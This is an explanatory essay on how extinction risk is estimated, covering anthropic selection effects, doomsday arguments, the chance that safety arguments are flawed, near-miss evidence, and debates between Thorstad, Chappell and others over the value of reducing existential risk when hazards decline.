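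Some dangers are partly natural, such as a new disease that arises as diseases always have and then spreads by air travel. Such a disease would carry an extinction risk above 1 in 1,000 per year only if modern conditions made it 14 to 870 times more dangerous than in the past, depending on the bound on natural risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the purely human-made risks are probably larger than the natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would still have been more than four times the highest bound on natural risk.

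Without a record, people have to rely on models and opinion. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed dozens of published estimates of existential hazards. In 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, the estimate rested at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Two estimates of the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza differed by a factor of more than ten million, though both came from the same simple model. Published estimates can therefore fall a very long way because different people made them, even if the risk has not changed.

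### Survivors always see a clean record

Nobody would be left to find evidence of a disaster that killed everyone. If a thousand civilisations each faced a 20% risk of extinction per century, about a hundred would survive ten centuries, and they would find no extinction in their past, just as a safe civilisation would.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people therefore systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. In its example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Among the periods that people survive, only one in eleven contains an eruption, so the true probability is 5.5 times the frequency survivors would find in the geological record.

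Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this invalidates their bound. A species needs time to develop scientists who can study fossils, so any such scientists will find that their species has a fairly long past. But if the extinction rate were very high, most species that survived long enough to study fossils would have developed scientists unusually early, and would find a short past. In the simplest model, correcting for this effect raises the bounds by less than a factor of two. The correction becomes large only if a species takes almost exactly 200,000 years to produce scientists, with hardly any chance of producing them earlier. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because symbolic art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as much as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

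Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is necessary because the example leaves out the most important evidence, which is that humanity has survived. At the example's odds, humanity has a 55% chance of surviving each period and about a 1 in 10^26 chance of surviving a hundred. Surviving that long is therefore strong evidence that the chance of an eruption is below 50% per period. According to Thomas, this evidence exactly cancels the bias, so survivors who find an eruption in one period out of eleven should conclude that the probability is about one in eleven.

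Thomas imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and studies the Earth's rocks from there. Jill would exist whatever happened on Earth, so she needn't worry about selection and can estimate the risk directly from how often eruptions occurred. Jack, on Earth, has seen the same rocks. The only thing he knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack, and it's hard to see how he could learn anything about volcanoes from that. Thomas admits that one step depends on a disputed view of how people should reason about who they are in the world. Even so, the argument is persuasive, and it makes a clean record better evidence of low risk than Ćirković and colleagues allow.

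Humanity's survival so far is not good evidence that the risk of extinction is falling. Anyone alive to check would find no past human extinction, whether the risk had fallen, risen or stayed the same.

### Doomsday arguments and the number of threats

The doomsday argument, which is more controversial, starts from humanity's place in time. Suppose that civilisations either die out early or spread through their galaxies and end up with R times as many people. If you think of yourself as a random choice from all the humans who will ever live, you are R times less likely to be among the early ones in a humanity that spreads than in one that dies out early. If both outcomes seemed equally likely beforehand and R is a billion, the chance of a long future drops to about one in a billion.

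Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, point out that the universe may contain many civilisations. Each has the same number of early people whether or not it is doomed, so being early doesn't suggest that our own civilisation in particular is doomed. But being early does suggest that most civilisations die young, which makes our own prospects worse. If most lasted, most people would live late in enormous civilisations.

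They then suppose that civilisations face N independent threats, and that the fraction surviving each one could equally well be anything from none to all. The chance of surviving them all is 1 in 2^N before anyone takes their own position into account. Afterwards it is roughly

N!/(ln R)^N

when ln R is much larger than N. With R at a billion, their exact formula gives these figures:

| Threats | Chance of survival beforehand | Chance after the update |
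|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.46% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.003% |

This is far less gloomy than one in a billion, but it gets worse quickly as threats are added. The result also depends heavily on beliefs about undiscovered threats. In another version, half of all civilisations survive each threat and the number of threats is unknown, with an average of about three. Before the update, the chance of survival is about 40%. (The paper prints 80%, twice what its formulas give.) The update lowers the chance to between 2% and 3% if the probability of facing a very large number of threats drops off steeply, and to about 4 in a million if that probability drops off more gently. Nobody has evidence that would show which assumption is right.

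Researchers disagree about whether people should update in this way at all. The effect disappears if you count yourself as a random choice from everyone who might have existed, and Gerig and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether that assumption is right. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) describes Neal's objection that a person's place in the order of births should only be used to rule out totals smaller than the number of people already born. Beard and colleagues found published estimates from doomsday arguments ranging from a risk below 2.5% over the next 5,100 years to 20% over the next century, and rated these arguments very low on three of their four criteria.

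Some relevant evidence may come from telescopes. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) models civilisations that expand across the universe. It counts possible people as well as actual ones, and gets a pessimistic estimate of our chances. A survey of the sky could partly reverse that pessimism, even if it found no other civilisations. The estimate would then change because of what we learned about places millions of light years away, with no change in the danger on Earth.

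### When the argument may be wrong

Most claims that a risk is extremely small rest on an argument, and arguments can contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write A for "the argument is sound" and X for the catastrophe, and split the probability in two:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report concludes that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world, and there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is seriously flawed. If the argument is flawed, the risk is probably still small, say 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and the experiment destroys the world is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The chance that the argument is sound and the experiment destroys the world anyway is only about one in a billion. The total risk is therefore about one in a million, a thousand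 times higher than the report's estimate.

Lowering the first term hardly changes the estimate. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that it would produce a disastrous black hole. If the report in the example had given a figure of 10^−40 instead of one in a billion, the justified estimate would have been only a tenth of a per cent lower.

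A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored a reaction in one of the ingredients. A safety study for an earlier collider, the RHIC in New York, put one of the risks below 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

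The RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom argued that its safety case had overlooked a selection effect, since observers can only live where planets have survived. Ord and colleagues treat this as a proven flaw, but Thomas rejects Tegmark and Bostrom's correction along with the others. If Thomas is right, the mistake was in the correction, and it stood for nearly twenty years. Either way, a mistake in assessing the risk went uncorrected for years.

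A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower, but the risk can be only slightly below one in a billion, while it could be far above it. Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own reasoning. Even if that reasoning has a 90% chance of being wrong, the estimate would rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

This means that a justified estimate of an exponentially declining risk stops falling once it reaches a level set by the argument's reliability. Suppose somebody argues that the hazard starts at one in six per century and halves every century. After 18 centuries the model's figure is below one in a million, and after 30 it is about 1 in 6 billion. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has missed some lasting danger of 1 in 1,000 per century, the justified estimate levels off near one in a million.

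The risk itself may keep falling even if the estimate stops at one in a million. A possible flaw in the argument that keeps the estimate there lowers humanity's long-run odds far less than a real floor at that level would, because the argument is either sound or flawed for all centuries, not newly at risk of being flawed in each one. Humanity has a 69% chance of lasting forever if the argument is sound and no chance if it is flawed, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw lowers the overall chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The estimate will also start falling again, very slowly, because long survival is evidence against the flaw. After 100,000 years, the estimate would be about 1 in 2.7 million.

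So the reply is right that a limit on how low we can show the risk to be is not a limit on the risk itself, but this is less reassuring than the example suggests. One reason is that new dangers need new safety arguments. If every century brings a technology that needs its own argument, and each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, then the risks add up over time, and the actual risk never falls below one in a million per century.

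A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is reasonable for a careful paper about one experiment, but far too low for a claim that covers every danger, known and unknown, for thousands of years. If there is a 50% chance that the case for an exponential decline is wrong and the risk settles at some constant level, that halves humanity's chance of lasting forever.

Several independent arguments can help show that a risk is low. In the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, physicists first argued that any black holes would evaporate. They then argued that black holes stable enough to last would probably keep an electric charge, and that cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that got stuck in the Earth. Finally, they argued that if both points were wrong, the fastest-growing black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. The danger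 would be real only if all three arguments failed. A case for a general decline in extinction risk would also need several arguments, each of which would hold even if the others failed.

### What would count as evidence

An observation is good evidence that a risk has fallen if it would be much less likely had the risk stayed the same or always been low. By this standard, survival alone is weak evidence. Suppose the risk of some catastrophe is 1% in the first decade, and then either stays at 1% per decade or halves every decade. Three decades without the catastrophe are only 1.3% more likely if the risk halves than if it stays the same.

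Smaller events can provide much better evidence. Suppose the same danger also produces minor disasters or near misses, and people count 20 in the first decade, 10 in the second and 5 in the third. Those counts are about 150 times as likely if the rate halves every decade as if it is constant. Ord and colleagues recommend this sort of check for risk models in general, because people can notice when a model wrongly predicts how often small disasters happen. Beard and colleagues describe a similar use of near misses, proposed by Gordon Woo. If an asteroid of a certain size hits the Earth with a probability of 0.4% per year, a century of records will probably contain no impact, but it may contain several near misses.

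The counts are useful only if people keep reporting incidents in the same way, and if each incident is no more likely than before to turn into a catastrophe. Past records can also mislead when disasters are heavy-tailed, as *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) shows with war deaths. Wars appear to have become deadlier in raw numbers but less deadly relative to world population, especially over the past century. The book calls both readings naive, because a few extreme wars dominate the totals and one more could change the apparent trend.

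Changes to the danger itself are stronger evidence than any count. If inspectors watch a country destroy its last stock of a pathogen, that stock can't leak. An estimate of the risk can fall without any such change. A survey that finds no large asteroid heading for the Earth lowers the estimate at once, but the asteroids stay on the same paths. A spacecraft that can push an asteroid off course, as one has done in a test, lowers the hazard itself, provided that somebody keeps one ready. Both are worth having, but the survey mostly shows that the risk was already lower than people thought.

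Safeguards can also be tested in parts. Showing directly that a system lets through fewer than one disaster in a million would take about 2.3 million trials without a failure, by the same standard as the weaker bound on natural risk. If the system has three layers and each has to stop 99 out of 100 disasters, 230 trials of each layer without a failure would be enough, or 690 altogether. But this smaller number is enough only if the layers fail independently, so testers would have to devote much of their effort to trying to defeat all three at once. Beard and colleagues favour Bayesian networks for this kind of analysis because they represent how the failure of one part changes the odds for the others.

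None of this would show that the total risk was falling if new dangers kept arriving. For that, people would have to see each new technology start out less dangerous than the last. Before a technology spreads, they could write down how many accidents of each kind they expect in its early years, then compare the forecasts with what happens. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess a risk objectively while a rival team tries to show that the danger is real. If the forecasts proved accurate and the early accidents became rarer and milder with each new technology, that would be evidence of the kind of decline that long-run survival requires.

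As the risk fell, near misses would gradually become too rare to measure it. If they start at 20 per decade and halve every decade, then after a century there will be about one every 500 years. People could by then have excellent evidence that the risk had fallen a thousandfold, but they would have to wait thousands of years to find out whether it was still falling.

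## How does the rate of decline change the value of reducing risk now?

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war that kills everyone would be many times worse than a war that kills 99% of humanity, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future in their decisions, often conclude that reducing the risk of extinction is astronomically more valuable than relieving poverty or disease. But people who survive this century's dangers still have to survive the next century's. If later risks stay high, there is much less future to save, so philosophers argue about how risk will change over time.

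### Thorstad's two models

Thorstad begins *High risk, low reward* with the Simple Model, which he takes from Ord. In this model, every century of human life has the same value and carries the same risk r, and a century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected number of future centuries is (1 − r)/r, which is 4 at a risk of 20% and 999 at a risk of 0.1%.

If somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks unchanged, the gain is f centuries of human life, whatever r is. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and even eliminating it is worth only one century. When the risk is higher, the cut is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly.

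This is a problem for the view that a high risk makes reducing it more important. If the cut is a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is high. Removing one point is worth half a century at a risk of 2%, but a twentieth of a century at 20%. Thorstad also considers a future in which the nth century is worth n times the present one. Cutting the risk by a tenth is then worth 50 present centuries if the risk is 0.2%, but only half of one if it is 20%.

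His second model is a time of perils. The risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops to a low level for good. Nearly all the value of a large gain comes from the term

f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × (expected number of centuries after the perils)

Reducing risk now has large value only if the perilous period is short and the risk after it is very low. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the perilous period, and we cut this century's risk by a tenth. If the period lasts two centuries, the gain is 16 centuries when the later risk is 0.1% per century, and 160 when it is 0.01%. If it lasts twenty centuries, the gains are only 0.4 and 3. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who has the same chance on every day of this year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, while the second will almost certainly die anyway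 and might do better to enjoy the time left.

### A gradual decline

In Thorstad's second model, the risk drops in one step and then stays constant. The same method works for a risk that falls geometrically. Cutting the first century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving that century, and the chance of reaching every later date rises in the same proportion. The gain is therefore

f × r/(1 − r) × (expected number of future centuries)

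where r is now the risk in the first century. If r is one in six and f is 10%, the cut makes the expected future 2% longer, whatever happens to the risk afterwards.

If humanity has any chance of lasting forever, the expected number of centuries it will survive is infinite, so a comparison needs a time limit. The table uses ten million centuries, or a billion years.

| Hazard after the first century | Expected centuries | Value of a 10% cut now, in centuries |
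|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5 | 0.1 |
| Falls 1% each century | 5.4 | 0.11 |
| Falls 2% each century | 1,100 | 22 |
| Falls 5% each century | 261,000 | 5,200 |
| Falls 10% each century | 1.6 million | 32,000 |
| Halves each century | 6.9 million | 139,000 |
| Falls as 1/n | 580,000 | 12,000 |

The same cut is worth over a million times as much if the hazard falls by half each century as if it falls by 1%. The 1% decline is again hardly better than no decline. Under the 1/n schedule, extinction is eventually certain, but over a billion years the cut is worth more than twice as much as under a 5% decline.

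The larger figures depend heavily on the time limit. With a limit of a million years instead of a billion, the cut is worth about 139 centuries if the hazard halves, and still a tenth of a century if the risk is constant.

A geometric decline also changes Thorstad's conclusion about pessimism. Pessimism about the present strengthens the case for reducing risk if the decline is fast, but nearly eliminates it if the decline is slow. Over a long enough period, a proportional cut is most valuable when the first century's risk equals the rate of decline. If the hazard halves every century, the value of a 10% cut rises from about 10,000 centuries at a first-century risk of 1% to 139,000 at one in six, and peaks at a risk of 50%. If the hazard falls by only 1% a century, the same cut is worth about 3,700 centuries at a first-century risk of 1%, but a ninth of a century at one in six.

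All these figures assume that the cut removes the danger instead of postponing it. If the same hazard moved from this century to the next, humanity's chance of surviving both centuries would not change. The cut would then be worth less than two years, even on the halving schedule. Delaying a dangerous technology may only postpone the hazard in this way.

### Cutting the risk once or speeding up its decline

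If extinction risk declines geometrically, raising the rate of decline from 1% to 2% a century halves the cumulative hazard. With a first-century risk of one in six, this raises humanity's chance of surviving forever from 1 in 83 million to about 1 in 9,100 and adds about 1,100 expected centuries over a billion years. Eliminating this century's risk without changing the rate of decline would add only 1.1 expected centuries. To halve the cumulative hazard by temporarily eliminating risk, people would have to keep it at zero for 69 centuries.

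The advantage is much smaller if the risk is already falling fast. If the risk halves every century, half of the cumulative hazard comes in the first century. Raising the rate of decline from 50% to 51% would then add about 50,000 centuries, fewer than the 139,000 from a one-off cut of 10%.

It is also hard to see how anyone today could make the risk fall faster for thousands of years. When the rate of decline rises from 1% to 2%, about 60% of the reduction in cumulative hazard comes after the first 10,000 years. An institution founded now to produce that reduction would have to work for longer than any institution has lasted. Thorstad grants that new institutions might reduce risk for several centuries, but doubts that they or their successors would still do so in millions of years.

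The Rethink Priorities report *How bad would human extinction be?* examines 20 combinations of risk and growth in value, including exponentially decreasing risk. It finds that the value of an intervention depends heavily on its persistence, meaning how long it keeps risk down. An intervention must be fairly persistent to have great value, and the report says such persistence could be implausible. If risk falls quickly, however, a reduction that lasts one century can be enough, because later risks are small anyway.

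### Cumulative risk and risk per century

Bostrom once gave what he called a conservative estimate of about 10^16 future lives, assuming a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in 100 million would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this reduction may not be as small as it sounds, because it has to be a reduction in the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. After the reduction, the chance of surviving all ten million centuries must be at least one in 100 million. If the risk is the same in every century, it must then be below about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad prints 1.6, but his formula gives 1.8.) That is roughly 90,000 times lower than Ord's one in six.

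People today can influence the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few. Thorstad therefore thinks estimates should start from the risk per century, and that quoting a small change in cumulative risk hides how much would have to change.

Bostrom considers lowering the cumulative risk of extinction by one in 100 million. How hard that would be depends on how fast the risk declines. Suppose this century's risk is one in six. If the hazard halves every century, cutting this century's risk by one 14-millionth of its value would be enough. If the hazard falls by 1% a century instead, eliminating all risk for three centuries would not be quite enough.

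The choice of curve can also decide whether a policy is worth its cost. Thorstad discusses an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological extinction by 1%. They assume that Earth will support ten billion people for a million years if no such catastrophe happens. At a biological risk of 2% per century, the highest they consider, the programme costs about 12.5 cents for each year of life it saves. Thorstad adds the other dangers, bringing the total risk to 20% in every century, and assumes that the programme reduces risk only in this century. The cost then rises to $250 per year of life saved, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

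Now suppose the total hazard starts at the same level but halves every century. The programme still works only in this century and the other dangers remain, but the cost falls to about 16 cents. Thorstad sets the time of perils aside in this paper, so his revised figures hold only if no such decline occurs.

### Is a small chance of a rapid decline enough?

Nobody knows which curve is right, so an expected value calculation has to average over them. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that Thorstad's conclusion fails under this averaging. Thorstad calls the arguments for a time of perils inconclusive, but even a 1% credence in extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. With 99% credence in a constant risk of one in six and 1% in a hazard that halves every century, a 10% cut is worth about 1,400 centuries, nearly all of which comes from the halving case.

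The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar calculation in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a state of almost no risk is possible and, if it is, a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after averting one disaster. Averting the disaster would then be a hundredth as valuable as if that state were certain to follow. That is a small reduction if the future could contain 10^52 people, a figure the post takes from Bostrom.

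The arithmetic is sound, but it requires some credence in a fast decline. If the first-century risk is one in six and the hazard is certain to fall by 1% a century, the 10% cut is worth 0.11 centuries. A one-in-a-million credence that the hazard will halve each century adds more than that to the cut's expected value.

Thorstad answers in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, that such a credence needs an argument. Anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes. His example is a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever, and he might give it a probability below 10^−100. The time of perils combines several strong claims: the risk is very high now, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and it will stay low for a million years or more. He doesn't think it's obvious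 that the combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10^−15. He also rejects the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall, such as growing wisdom, greater wealth and space settlement.

The comparison with carols seems unfair, because most people want to survive and will work to reduce the danger, while nobody is working towards endless carols. The claims are not independent either, since whatever made the risk fall so far might also keep it low. Chappell replies in the comments that people can reasonably start from different probabilities, and that Thorstad can't assume his own are the default. But neither gives a detailed argument for a particular figure, and someone whose credence in a rapid decline is 10^−15 has no reason to accept Chappell's conclusion.

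A reader of Chappell's post also objected that someone who expects the risk to keep halving must eventually predict a risk of one in 10^18 per century, which looks wildly overconfident. The reader later withdrew the objection after working out that the expected future is also infinite if the risk falls only as 1/N. This is true, but the expected future may grow very slowly as the period considered gets longer. If the risks in successive centuries are 1/6, 1/7, 1/8 and so on, the expected future over a billion years is only 72 centuries, and cutting this century's risk by 10% adds 1.4 centuries. A prediction less extreme than continued halving can therefore also remove most of the value of reducing risk now.

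Thorstad adds that each further appeal to a small probability weakens the longtermist case. If a rapid decline has a 1% probability, and the case for acting also needs two further assumptions with a 1% probability each, the 139,000 centuries shrink to 0.14. Bentham's Bulldog starts from 10^52 people, which leaves room for more of these reductions, but that number also needs support.

Some philosophers think tiny probabilities of huge rewards shouldn't decide what people do, even if the expected value is high. In the standard example, Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises Pascal an astronomical reward for his wallet. Pascal almost certainly won't get the reward, but if he maximises expected value he has to hand over the wallet. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour has the mugger use research on existential risk to mug one of Pascal's descendants in the same way. Chappell considers a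 rapid decline far more credible than a mugger's promise, and in *X-risk agnosticism* he rejects devoting almost all of the world's resources to reducing existential risk.

People insure their houses against fires that are less likely than 1%, so a 1% probability isn't tiny by ordinary standards. But it may be too high. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, lists 18 premises that the case may need if advanced AI ends the perils, and thinks a low credence in the whole case is reasonable. If all 18 were necessary and independent, a 90% probability for each would give 15% for the whole case, and 75% for each would give 0.6%. Bernard warns that some may not be necessary.

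The probability that risk declines rapidly and that a particular action averts a catastrophe is even lower. Thorstad quotes an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that $1 billion of well-aimed spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Multiplying this by a 1% credence in a rapid decline gives 1 in 10 million. The mathematician Émile Borel recommended ignoring probabilities of about one in a million, which would exclude this one, but it is well above the threshold of 5 in 10^16 that Bradley Monton proposed more recently.

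Someone who refuses to act on such small probabilities may still have good reason to reduce the risk, because extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time. With eight billion people alive, cutting a one-in-six risk by a tenth would prevent about 130 million deaths in expectation, whatever happens to the risk in later centuries.
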